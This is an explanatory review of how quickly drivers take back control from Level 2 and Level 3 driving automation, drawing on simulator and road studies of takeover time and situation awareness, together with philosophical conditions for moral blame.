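# Takeover time and whether a few seconds are enough for responsible control

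## Handing control back to a person, and when blame is in question

Cars and aircraft can now steer themselves and hold their speed for long stretches, but most systems that do this still depend on a person who can take over. If the automation encounters a situation its designers did not plan for, or part of it breaks, control passes back to the driver or pilot, sometimes only seconds before a collision. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have measured how quickly and how well people respond when this happens. Philosophers, working mostly separately, have asked when it is fair to blame someone for what they did or failed to do. Both bodies of work are relevant when a person takes over and still crashes.

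A car is driving itself at 100 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway while its driver reads, and a stationary car is blocking the lane ahead. The moving car covers 27.8 metres every second, so it is 278 metres from the stationary car ten seconds before a collision, 194 metres away at seven seconds and 56 metres away at two.

Those figures overstate the time the driver has, because the car also needs room to stop. If hard braking on a dry road slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or about 48 metres. At its initial speed the car would cover that distance in 1.7 seconds, so the driver has to subtract 1.7 seconds from the time she seems to have.

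| Time left at the first sign of trouble | Distance to the stationary car | Latest moment at which full braking still avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 56 m | 0.3 s |
| 7 s | 194 m | 5.3 s |
| 10 s | 278 m | 8.3 s |

With two seconds left, braking alone is very unlikely to prevent a collision. A driver who brakes fully after one second still hits the stationary car at about 65 km/h. Steering around it may take less distance, but whether that is safe depends on what is in the next lane, which a driver who has been reading does not know.

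### The terms researchers use

Suppose the car detects the obstacle 194 metres away and sounds a chime. The chime is a *takeover request*, a signal from the automation for the person to resume control. The *time budget*, here seven seconds, is the time from the request, or from the first sign of trouble if no request comes, until the collision or the system's limit. The driver drops her book, looks up and presses the brake three seconds after the chime. Those three seconds are her *takeover time*. *Takeover quality* is how safely she handles the car from then on.

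Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and traced the confusion to 73 of them. *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), an influential early experiment, used "take-over time" for the length of warning the driver got, which is the time budget defined above. Later papers mostly use the phrase for the time the driver takes to respond, so a reader who misses the change can mistake a seven-second warning for a seven-second reaction.

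Maggi and colleagues describe how ISO, the international standards body, divides the budget into the takeover time, the time the driver then needs to carry out a suitable manoeuvre, and any time left over. If the driver on the motorway has a budget of seven seconds, first steers after 3 seconds and needs another 2.5 seconds to clear the lane, she has 1.5 seconds to spare. With a budget of five seconds, she would be half a second short even though she did everything right.

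What counts as taking over depends partly on how it is measured. Most of the studies in that review count it from a steering or braking input above a set threshold, although the driver's attention has usually returned to the road before that. The first firm input commonly also switches off the automation. So a driver who grabs the wheel as soon as she hears the chime, just to be safe, may be in sole charge of a car at 100 km/h before she has worked out why it sounded.

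A driver taking back control needs *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and predicting what it will do next. The driver has to see the car ahead, realise that it is stationary, not just slow, and anticipate that the van in the next lane will be alongside in two seconds. After only a glance, the driver may have seen the car without realising that it is stationary or anticipating where the van will be.

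Finally, in a *silent failure*, the automation fails or reaches a limit without warning the driver. For example, the sensors might not detect the stationary car at all, so her car continues at a steady 100 km/h. The time budget then starts at the first sign of trouble, which she may miss if she is reading.

### What the driver has to do at Level 2 and Level 3

The kind of system in the car determines whether the driver should have been reading. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 by the role each leaves to the person.

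At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, and the driver must supervise it throughout. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) describes supervising as monitoring the feature, responding when it does something inappropriate, and doing the rest of the driving. PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts it more bluntly: "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with your feet off the pedals. Drivers who neglect this role still have it, as in SAE International's example of a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control holds the gap to the car in front.

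SAE International reserves the term "system failure" for malfunctions, which excludes brief lapses caused by the design limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 feature. A Level 2 car that runs towards a stationary vehicle on the motorway because its sensors are poor at detecting such objects has therefore not had a system failure, and the driver is expected to compensate for that weakness.

At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within certain conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association of carmakers, the person has no obligation to watch the road or supervise the feature, but must hold a licence and always be available to resume driving. SAE International calls this state *receptivity* and distinguishes it from monitoring using the example of a fire alarm, which people notice when it goes off even if they haven't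 been watching it.

Receptivity includes noticing obvious vehicle failures as well as takeover requests. If part of the steering linkage breaks and the car lurches to the left, SAE International expects the Level 3 user to notice and step in, even without a request. It doesn't expect the user to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror on a free-flowing highway, because nothing makes that failure apparent. In the motorway scene, the system misses the stationary car and issues no request, and the ride stays smooth. Under these definitions, a Level 3 driver who keeps reading until the impact has not neglected any duty, although the same behaviour would clearly breach the driver's duty at Level 2.

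The standard is vague about how much time a Level 3 user should get. Its 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (iTeh Standards), which SAE International wrote with ISO, has the system keep driving for "at least several seconds" after a request to take over. It also describes a vehicle function that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path if the user still does not respond. In *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (TimesLIVE, 2026), a Reuters report, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, gave a figure of at least six seconds of further driving (167 metres at 100 km/h), and probably much more.

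The Level 2 version of the scene is by far the more common one for now, because almost every assisted-driving system on the market is Level 2, according to the same report. Mercedes-Benz, the only carmaker to have introduced Level 3 in the United States, has halted its programme there. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that UN rules now allow Level 3 at up to 130 km/h in countries that adopt them, but that the Mercedes system reached only 95 km/h in Germany. It also reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 option from the facelifted 7 Series this year. Ford, by contrast, plans an eyes-off system from 2028, and *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that General Motors will introduce its own on the Escalade IQ and later extend it to its best-selling full-size SUVs and pickups.

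### Control and knowledge

Suppose the car hits the stationary vehicle. The driver was in her seat, and braking earlier would have changed the outcome, so she may have helped cause the crash. But causing something is different from being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame for it.

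Legal liability is a separate, unsettled question. S&P Global treats the manufacturer as liable once Level 3 is active, while a law journal article that TimesLIVE cites describes liability as murky. Either way, a court could make a carmaker pay without deciding whether the driver did anything wrong.

Philosophers usually place two conditions on moral blame. The *control condition* requires that the person had an adequate degree of control over what she did. The *knowledge condition*, or epistemic condition, requires that she was suitably aware of what she was doing and its possible consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second condition with John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that throws Mary to the ground. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse.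 The entry distinguishes four things he might need to be aware of: what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what could follow from it, and what else he could do.

Three seconds after a takeover chime, a driver may know very little about what she is doing. She knows that she is holding a steering wheel, but she may not yet know that holding it straight is aiming the car at a stationary vehicle, or that the lane beside her is free. Some philosophers hold that people are directly to blame only if the relevant beliefs are consciously in mind when they act, and on that view hardly anyone in an emergency would qualify. Others accept beliefs that a person holds without attending to them, such as an experienced driver's understanding that swerving without looking can kill someone. The second view fits ordinary judgement better, but it only helps with general knowledge, because a driver can't already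 have a belief about a van that appeared while she was reading.

Ignorance does not always excuse people, because they can be to blame for it. John might have walked past a sign above the button warning that it starts the treadmill. He would then be to blame for Mary's injury because of his earlier carelessness. Philosophers call this reasoning *tracing*. Similarly, the Level 2 driver with a book is ignorant of the road because she decided to read. The Level 3 driver's ignorance also results from a decision, but one that the system's terms of use permitted.

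A short takeover window mainly threatens the control condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one standard account takes the relevant control to be the ability to have done otherwise. The driver on the motorway seems to have that ability, since the brakes work, her foot reaches the pedal and she has made emergency stops before. But she may not have time to use it. With a two-second budget, "She could have braked" is true if it means that she is capable of braking, but false if it means that she could have braked fully in the 0.3 seconds she had left to save herself. A seven-second budget leaves more than five seconds, which makes the claim much harder to dismiss.

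Some philosophers deny that control requires alternatives. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Black, who is ready to make Jones perform an action but never has to, because Jones does it on his own. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he still seems responsible. Critics dispute whether the example rules out every alternative, but it led many philosophers to look instead at how an action comes about. Among them, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use *guidance control* to mean acting from one's own capacity to recognise and respond to reasons. On this account too, a person needs some time to respond to reasons, and can respond only to reasons they have noticed.

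On the usual view, knowledge and control are separate conditions for moral responsibility. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, some philosophers treat knowledge as one component of control, and a few deny that there is a distinct knowledge condition. Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, argues for keeping it. For a driver in a hurry, the two are hard to separate in practice, because the driver must find out what is happening and respond to it within the same few seconds.

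### Acting, understanding and choosing well

The time a driver needs to take over can mean the time until she acts, until she understands what is around her, or until she can choose well among her options. These times can differ widely. One driver may stamp on the brake at the sound of a chime before seeing anything. Another may take in a stationary car ahead and a van with a gap behind it, and still need a moment to decide between braking hard in front of whoever is following and moving over.

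Takeover time measures only how soon the driver acts. Because it is the easiest of the three to measure, people may be tempted to use it in place of the others. Maggi and colleagues cite Zeeb and colleagues' warning that drivers' response times do not represent the quality of a takeover. In the motorway scene, a driver who swerves into the van after 1.5 seconds has a better takeover time than one who checks her mirror and brakes after three seconds.

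Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator two different warning times and found that the shorter warning made their decisions and reactions faster but generally worse. A quick response may therefore reflect how little time the driver had, so it is weak evidence that she had enough.

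## How quickly drivers act after a takeover request

Gold and colleagues timed each step of the takeover separately. They put 32 BMW employees in a full car body on a moving simulator platform, travelling at 120 km/h on a simulated three-lane motorway. They told the drivers that the automation was flawless and that they didn't need to watch it unless they received a takeover request, and gave them a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 15 minutes, a tone sounded as the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed a crash blocking the lane. Half of the drivers had five seconds before they would hit it, and the rest had seven. The automation kept driving until they steered or braked.

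On average, drivers looked away from what they were doing 0.5 seconds after a takeover request, had their hands on the steering wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*). *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that drivers made their first deliberate input, meaning more than 2 degrees of steering or 10% of the brake pedal's travel, after 2.10 seconds with the shorter warning and 2.89 seconds with the longer one.

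The average mirror check came no earlier than the average first braking or steering input. This suggests that many drivers acted before they knew what was behind them, though averages don't show what any single driver did, and not everyone checked a mirror.

Another group drove the same stretch by hand and came upon the same crash without a tone. When the crash came into view with five seconds left, they responded after 1.23 seconds on average. Switching from the tablet back to driving therefore seems to have added roughly 0.9 seconds to the others' response time, although the 1.23-second average comes from only four people after exclusions.

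### The average across 129 studies

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. The studies provided 520 mean takeover times for different groups and conditions, and these means averaged 2.72 seconds.

Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, a spread far too wide to reflect differences in people's reflexes. The slowest comes from an experiment by Politis and colleagues in which the system counted down from 60 seconds and drivers took over after nearly 20. A takeover time of 0.87 seconds comes from an experiment by de Winter and colleagues, who asked people to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared.

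Differences between experiments make it hard to tell what caused a fast or slow response, so Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. The table shows the average differences.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time | Five or fewer studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s | Yes |
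| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s | Yes |
| Visual task with the hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s | |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Yes |
| Request instead of only the hazard itself | −0.58 s | |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | |
| Request with sound instead of a visual-only one | −1.41 s | Yes |

Holding a device slows drivers much more than looking at one. Drivers reading from a mounted screen take about 0.3 seconds longer to act than drivers with no other task, while those using a handheld device take more than a second longer. Zhang and colleagues explain this by citing their other work, which showed that drivers take longer to move their arms back to the driving position than to notice and process the request.

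A later meta-analysis, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), supports this. It pooled 42 papers and sorted the tasks by whether they occupied the eyes, ears, hands or mind. Tasks that occupied the eyes and mind lengthened takeover time, and tasks that occupied the hands as well lengthened it more. Most of the other factors it tested had no statistically significant influence on the effect.

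Drivers also take over much faster when the situation is urgent. Across all the studies, the mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds at high urgency, 3.03 at medium and 3.95 at low. However, Zhang and colleagues counted a situation as highly urgent if a collision was no more than eight seconds away or if the experimenter had told people to react as fast as they could. Some of the speed in the high-urgency group may come from that instruction.

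### An estimate for the driver with the book

Zhang and colleagues combined these factors in a model fitted to all 520 means. The model predicts the natural logarithm of the takeover time, so each factor multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. Their baseline is a driver using Level 3 automation who is doing a visual task with free hands and hears a request in an urgent situation, with no other road users to consider.

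| Term | Contribution to the logarithm |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.062 |
| Level 3 or above | +0.285 |
| Request includes a sound | −0.213 |
| Visual task | +0.098 |
| High urgency | −0.466 |
| Total | 0.766 |

The predicted time for the baseline is exp(0.766), or 2.15 seconds. The Level 3 driver on the motorway, seven seconds from a stationary car, differs from the baseline in two ways. She is holding a book, which adds 0.231 if we count it as a handheld device, and she has to allow for the van in the next lane, which adds 0.182. Her total is 1.179, so her predicted time is exp(1.179), or 3.25 seconds.

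In this model, a handheld device lengthens the takeover by 26% and traffic lengthens it by 20%, whatever the other conditions. Each therefore adds more seconds when the driver is already slow. A handheld device adds 0.56 seconds in the urgent baseline. At low urgency, the same driver takes 3.43 seconds with free hands, and the device adds 0.89 seconds.

That is about two seconds before the 5.3-second limit for full braking with a seven-second budget. With a five-second budget, the limit is 3.26 seconds after the chime. The average driver in her position would then have about a hundredth of a second to spare, and anyone slower would have to steer around the car or hit it.

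The baseline estimate of 2.15 seconds is rough because results differ widely between studies, even when every factor in the model stays the same. Zhang and colleagues put the variance between studies at 0.136 on the logarithmic scale, a standard deviation of about 0.37. Moving one standard deviation down or up changes the baseline to 1.5 or 3.1 seconds. They suspect the variation comes from influences that many papers don't record, such as how loud the request was and whether the driver was tired.

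### Why a measured time is not the time a driver needs

A driver who takes over in three seconds may have been able to do it faster. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between people's *ability* to intervene quickly and their *motivation* to do so, following Summala, who reviewed braking in ordinary driving. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust her seat before touching the controls, and the time this takes is included in her measured takeover time.

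Drivers tend to take longer to respond when they have more warning. In a review of 25 studies cited by Zhang and colleagues, Eriksson and Stanton found a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds' warning, 2.05 seconds when they had four, 2.69 when they had six and 3.04 when they had seven. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that drivers under no time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer.

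The findings on age are another hint that motivation matters. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time within experiments, including some that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70, even though older people react more slowly on simple laboratory tests. They suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait. The data can't confirm this, and the result would be the same if older drivers were less absorbed in a book or a phone.

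Motivation makes measured times overstate what drivers need, but other features of the experiments make drivers look faster than they would be on an ordinary journey. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and drivers respond about a second faster the second time they take over. Someone whose car has driven itself to work for months without incident has not had that practice. Gold and Bengler, in *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles*, saw the same learning effect even when the second hazard looked slightly different, and the quality of the takeover improved as well.

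Average takeover times also exclude drivers who don't respond in time. Suppose 20 drivers get a five-second warning, 18 of them respond after an average of 2.5 seconds, and two are still looking at their phones when the car hits the obstacle. The reported mean is 2.5 seconds, because the two have no takeover time to include. If the researchers counted those two as taking five seconds, the mean would be 2.75, which is still too low because they would have needed longer than that.

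These distortions work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. An average of 2.72 seconds fairly describes what people did in experiments, though it is a poor basis for saying that a particular driver who took four seconds was slow, or that one who had three seconds had enough time. The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers took, and they matter most for crashes.

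### What drivers give up when they hurry

In Gold and colleagues' experiment, one group of drivers got two seconds more warning than the other. On average, these drivers took 0.8 seconds longer to act, which left them 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. They braked less often, steered around the crash more often, and started the lane change earlier.

The five-second group did worse. Three of its drivers came to a complete stop unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The group also made fewer mirror and shoulder checks, although most drivers in both groups did not look over their shoulder into the blind spot. This caused no collisions because the experimenters had left the middle lane empty, but on a real motorway a driver who moved over without looking might have hit another car.

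The difference between the two warnings is less certain for peak acceleration after the request. Gold and colleagues recorded this because a car that brakes or turns close to the limit of its tyres' grip becomes unstable.

| Time until the crash | Average peak, after a takeover request | Average peak, driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 6.81 m/s² | 2.89 m/s² |
| 7 s | 5.67 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

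With so few drivers, the difference between 6.81 and 5.67 was not statistically significant, but the difference between automated and manual driving was significant at both warning times. Even with seven seconds after the tone, drivers taking over from automation handled the car more violently than manual drivers who had five. One thing the distracted drivers lacked was knowledge of the traffic around them, and two more seconds did not fully make up for it.

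Mok and colleagues (2015) gave drivers as little as two seconds in a pair of simulator experiments. In *Emergency, Automation Off*, 30 people watched a video while the car drove itself, and the automation then shut off 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a hazard. Most drivers given five or eight seconds got past the hazard safely, but few given two seconds did. These drivers faced a harder task than Gold and colleagues' did, because the car stopped steering at the moment of the alert, before anyone had a hand on the wheel.

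In the other experiment, 27 people had nothing else to do and mostly watched the road. The car was travelling at 72 km/h towards roadworks on a bend, where traffic pylons closed off one lane. Lu and colleagues describe the outcome similarly, saying that only a few of the drivers given two seconds coped safely. But if coping means staying between the pylons, six of the nine drivers given two seconds managed it, as did all 18 given longer. The two-second group stood out more for its erratic steering, which varied about two and a half times as much as the five-second group's.

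Drivers who were already watching the road often got through the bend with two seconds' warning, but rarely did it well. Five seconds was enough for that bend, but it may not be enough at 120 km/h with a crash ahead and a lane change to plan. Drivers in the study by Gold and colleagues struggled in that situation.

### How long a warning researchers recommend

Two reviews estimated how much warning drivers need. Radlmayr and Bengler (2015) looked at 11 studies that varied how long drivers had to take over, and judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Walch and colleagues (2017) discussed 17 studies and concluded that ten seconds seemed adequate, though they noted that the answer depends on the driver's state and the situation. Zhang and colleagues summarise both reviews but give no figure of their own. They warn that average takeover times can't show how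 likely a crash is or how much warning would be safe.

The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed commonly give drivers seven seconds to take over. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study of how cars should present takeover requests, also gives drivers seven seconds before the system reaches its limit. Liang and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the drivers studied by Gold and colleagues had poor awareness and because Eriksson and Stanton warn that seven seconds may not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers.

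Their review also lists the warnings that individual experiments tested and the budget each led to. The experimenters include Gold and colleagues, Clark and Feng, Huang and Pitts, and teams led by Dogan, Shahini and Wu.

| Experiment | Warnings tested | Mean takeover times | Suggested budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5, 7 s | 2.10, 2.89 s | 7 s or more |
| Clark and Feng | 4.5, 7.5 s | 2.07, 1.91 s | 7.5 s |
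| Dogan and colleagues | 4, 8 s | 2.28, 2.80 s | 8 s |
| Huang and Pitts | 4, 7 s | 1.75, 1.79 s | 7 s |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5, 8, 10 s | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s | 8 s or more |
| Wu and colleagues | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s | 15 s |

Drivers do not always take longer to respond when they have more time. Response times hardly changed in Huang and Pitts's study, and drivers in Clark and Feng's study responded slightly faster with the longer warning. In Wu and colleagues' study, drivers took longer to respond as the time budget rose to 11 seconds, then responded slightly faster at 15 seconds. Longer budgets therefore slow responses only on average, and the effect seems to level off.

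There is some reason to doubt the suggested budgets, because in five of these six experiments, and in eight of the 11 that Liang and colleagues list, the suggested budget is at least as long as the longest warning tested. An experiment that compares four seconds with seven can show that drivers do better with seven, but it can't show that seven seconds is enough.

Liang and colleagues propose replacing the single figure with the car's prediction of how long this driver will take in this situation, plus a *takeover buffer*, a margin for carrying out the manoeuvre. They calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds from the experiments they list, and an average buffer of a further six seconds. They also cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a target rate.

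For the driver with the book, whose predicted takeover time is 3.25 seconds, a four-second buffer gives a budget of 7.25 seconds and a six-second buffer gives 9.25. The newer approach therefore produces budgets between the older recommendations of seven and ten seconds. This only mildly supports either recommendation, because the six-second average is based on suggested budgets and shares their weakness.

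Liang and colleagues suggest that takeovers go better and then worse as warning time increases, but they don't quantify the effect. When the hazard is still far away, a driver may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. The right warning time also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker found that seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

### Takeovers on real roads

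Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which might make them slower to respond. More realistic simulators did not produce significantly different takeover times in the pooled analysis, but even those pose no danger to the driver. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are more reliable for showing what speeds drivers up or slows them down than for measuring exact takeover times.

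Responses have been faster in the road data so far. Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers from the vehicles of four manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from these data, less than half the 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' pool. Averages for the individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Companies usually test such vehicles with drivers employed to watch the road. If that was the case here, a low average is expected, and we can learn little from it about a driver who is reading.

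Researchers can study ordinary drivers on public roads with a *Wizard of Oz* car, in which a hidden person drives while posing as the automation. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues summarise these studies in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* People responded faster than in simulators and became faster over repeated rides, but it took at least 15 seconds before they were looking at the road as much as they do in normal driving.

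In their own experiment, they took eight professional driving assessors through Dutch traffic jams in such a car. The assessors received 54 non-urgent requests and 34 urgent ones, and took over another 43 times without being asked. The assessors kept checking the surrounding traffic even though a Level 3 system would not have required it, and described taking over as almost a reflex. However, the experimenters had told them to monitor the system, and assessing drivers is their job, so their readiness shows how a takeover can go when the person has been watching throughout.

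## How long drivers need to understand the traffic around them

Takeover times don't show what a driver knows about the traffic, so researchers have also tried to measure situation awareness itself.

### How researchers measure awareness

The most common way to measure a driver's understanding of traffic is to stop the scene and ask about it. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter blanks the simulator's screens partway through a drive and asks the driver what was happening, such as which lane a van was in and whether it was catching up. The driver answers from memory, so a wrong answer could mean that she never saw the van or that she saw it and forgot. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this criticism but cite several studies in which people with higher scores also did better at the task.

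In 1997, Gugerty used a similar test for driving. People watched an animated drive and then marked the positions of the surrounding cars on a view of the road from above. Researchers can therefore distinguish a driver who placed a van ten metres too far back from one who left it out. But the test also requires people to turn the view through a windscreen into a map, which they never do when driving.

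Eye tracking doesn't depend on drivers' memory. Researchers design a drive with *latent hazards*, which are places where a danger might emerge, and record whether the driver looks at them. For example, a parked lorry could hide a pedestrian. Drivers who look at the edge of the lorry before anyone steps out have probably understood the risk, but a glance doesn't prove it, because people can look at something without thinking about it.

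### Rebuilding a motorway from memory

Lu and colleagues used the view from above to find out how awareness grows with viewing time. They showed 34 people 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car doing about 100 km/h in the middle lane with four or six other cars around it. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the other cars on the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or at the same speed.

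| What participants had to judge | Viewing time after which accuracy stopped improving significantly |
|---|---|
| Which lane the cars were in | 3 s |
| How many cars there were | 7 s |
| Where the cars were | 12 s |
| How fast they were going, relative to the participant's car | Still improving at 20 s |

Some scenes are harder than others, so the researchers made a longer and a shorter version of each, both ending at the same moment. People who saw the longer version judged the number and positions of the cars more accurately in at least 20 of the 24 scenes, and the cars' speeds more accurately in 23.

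Speed probably comes last because people have to find a car before they can follow its movement. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Between two and four seconds into a clip, participants looked about equally at the road ahead and the mirrors. After seven seconds, they looked more at the road.

The 20-second figure probably overstates how long drivers need to notice a dangerous difference in speed. No car in these clips was more than 9 km/h faster or slower than the participant's own, and some differed by only 4.5 km/h. A car catching up at 4.5 km/h gets less than four metres closer in three seconds, which is hard to see in a mirror.

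In a later experiment with speed differences of 20 km/h, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020, *Take over! A video-clip study*) found that participants judged speeds in uneventful traffic better after three seconds than after one, but did not improve significantly between three and nine seconds. In clips where a car had stopped ahead and others were braking or accelerating, participants still judged speeds better after nine seconds than after six.

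The amount of traffic matters too. *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2017) fits curves to people's errors in counting cars in the first experiment. The error after *t* seconds is *c* + *a* × exp(−*bt*), where *a* is the part of the error that looking longer can remove, *b* is how quickly that part disappears and *c* is the error that remains however long people look. With four cars, *a* = 0.261, *b* = 0.824 and *c* = 0.018. With six, the removable part disappears more slowly and more error remains (*a* = 0.148, *b* = 0.328 and *c* = 0.072).

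| Viewing time | Counting error, 4 cars | Counting error, 6 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 13% | 18% |
| 3 s | 4% | 13% |
| 7 s | 2% | 9% |
| 20 s | 2% | 7% |

According to these curves, people take 2.8 seconds to eliminate 90% of the removable error with four cars and 7.0 seconds with six. The rates are rough estimates because each curve has three fitted values and only six clip lengths. An 18% error is also poor with six cars, since always answering "five" would give a 17% error.

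For this reason, Lu and colleagues do not recommend a single warning time. They also found that participants' sense of having had enough time was a poor guide to how well they understood the traffic. Participants felt better prepared after longer clips, but those who felt they had had enough time did not rebuild the scenes significantly better than those who didn't. A driver who sincerely reports feeling ready to take over may still have missed a nearby vehicle.

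### Anticipating a hazard

Drivers also have to anticipate dangers that haven't appeared yet. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) had drivers in a simulator do another task for more than a minute without looking at the road. They then had to take over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a latent hazard. People who drove manually throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than drivers who had four seconds.

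Lu and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least eight seconds' warning to detect the hazard as accurately as they would when already in control. The experiment tested no warning times between six and eight seconds, so the real threshold could be slightly lower.

Vlakveld and colleagues (2018) compared shorter warnings. Fifty people played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself for most of a 45-minute trip. Before each of eight latent hazards, they received a request to take over within either four or six seconds. On average, drivers given four seconds looked at 29% of the hazards, and those given six looked at 47%.

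On average, drivers given four seconds of warning looked at about two of the eight hazards, and drivers given six seconds looked at nearly four. Individual drivers differed a lot, with a standard deviation of 16 to 18 percentage points in each group, so some drivers given four seconds did as well as the average driver given six. The experiment had no group that drove by hand, so we can't tell how many of the eight hazards an attentive driver would have looked at.

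The eight-second figure can't be compared directly with the time budgets of seven or ten seconds in most takeover experiments. Those budgets run until the collision, while the eight seconds run only until the driver reaches the place where a hazard might appear. If a pedestrian then steps out from behind the lorry, the driver still needs time to stop.

### Choosing between braking and swerving

Drivers need to anticipate less when a stationary car is in plain view. Lu, Happee and de Winter tested whether people could decide what to do about one. They showed 32 people 28 clips in which their car drove at 100 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway. In 16 of the clips, which lasted one, three, six or nine seconds, a car had stopped ahead. In some of these, other cars also blocked the left lane, the right lane or both. After each clip, participants had five seconds to choose whether to evade left,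 evade right, brake or not take over.

With three to nine seconds of viewing, people chose correctly about 95% of the time when there was no hazard and 75–80% of the time when there was. After one second, they did poorly on both kinds of clip. One reason is that the stationary car held their attention. At the end of the one-second clips, only 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror if there was a hazard, compared with 48% if there wasn't.

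The wrong answers are more reassuring than the overall score. The table counts every response to the clips with a hazard, including the one-second clips.

| Response to a stationary car ahead | Number of responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice | 388 | 76% |
| Braked although a lane was free | 76 | 15% |
| Did not take over | 18 | 4% |
| Evaded into a blocked lane | 16 | 3% |
| No answer within five seconds | 14 | 3% |

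Most of the people who chose wrongly braked when they could have gone round the stationary car. This mistake was cautious but not harmless, because the clips ended 19 to 22 metres from the car, and a driver who braked hard from there, at 8 m/s², would still hit it at about 75 km/h.

When there was a hazard, people's decisions were not significantly more accurate after nine seconds of viewing than after one. A likely explanation, according to the researchers, is that the cars blocking the other lanes became apparent only near the end of each clip, so people who had watched for longer had little extra information about which way to go. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one to three seconds is enough to choose well.

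Participants also had more time than the length of the clip suggests, because the scene stopped while they decided. They took 2.1 seconds on average to answer, whereas a real car would have covered the last 22 metres in 0.8 seconds. So a correct answer after a three-second clip took about five seconds in total, and on the road it would usually have come after the crash.

### Whether a driver needs the whole scene

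Lu, Happee and de Winter found only a weak link between how accurately people rebuilt a traffic scene and how well they chose what to do, although the two should go together if good decisions depend on awareness. Across participants, decision accuracy had a correlation of 0.01 with errors in the number of cars and −0.07 with errors in their positions. The correlation with errors in relative speed was stronger, at −0.43, meaning that people who misjudged speeds tended to choose worse, but it did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

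These scores measure *global awareness*, knowledge of every car in the scene. A driver about to hit a stationary car needs to know about a van beside her, but not about a car 80 metres further on. The researchers therefore also measured *local awareness*, defined as whether participants remembered a car in the next lane within 15 metres of their own.

Even awareness of nearby cars did not predict choices well. When a car was blocking the left lane and the right lane was free, 90 responses were correct, but in 31% of those cases the participant then placed no car nearby on the left. Participants who chose wrongly were slightly more likely to remember the car than those who chose correctly.

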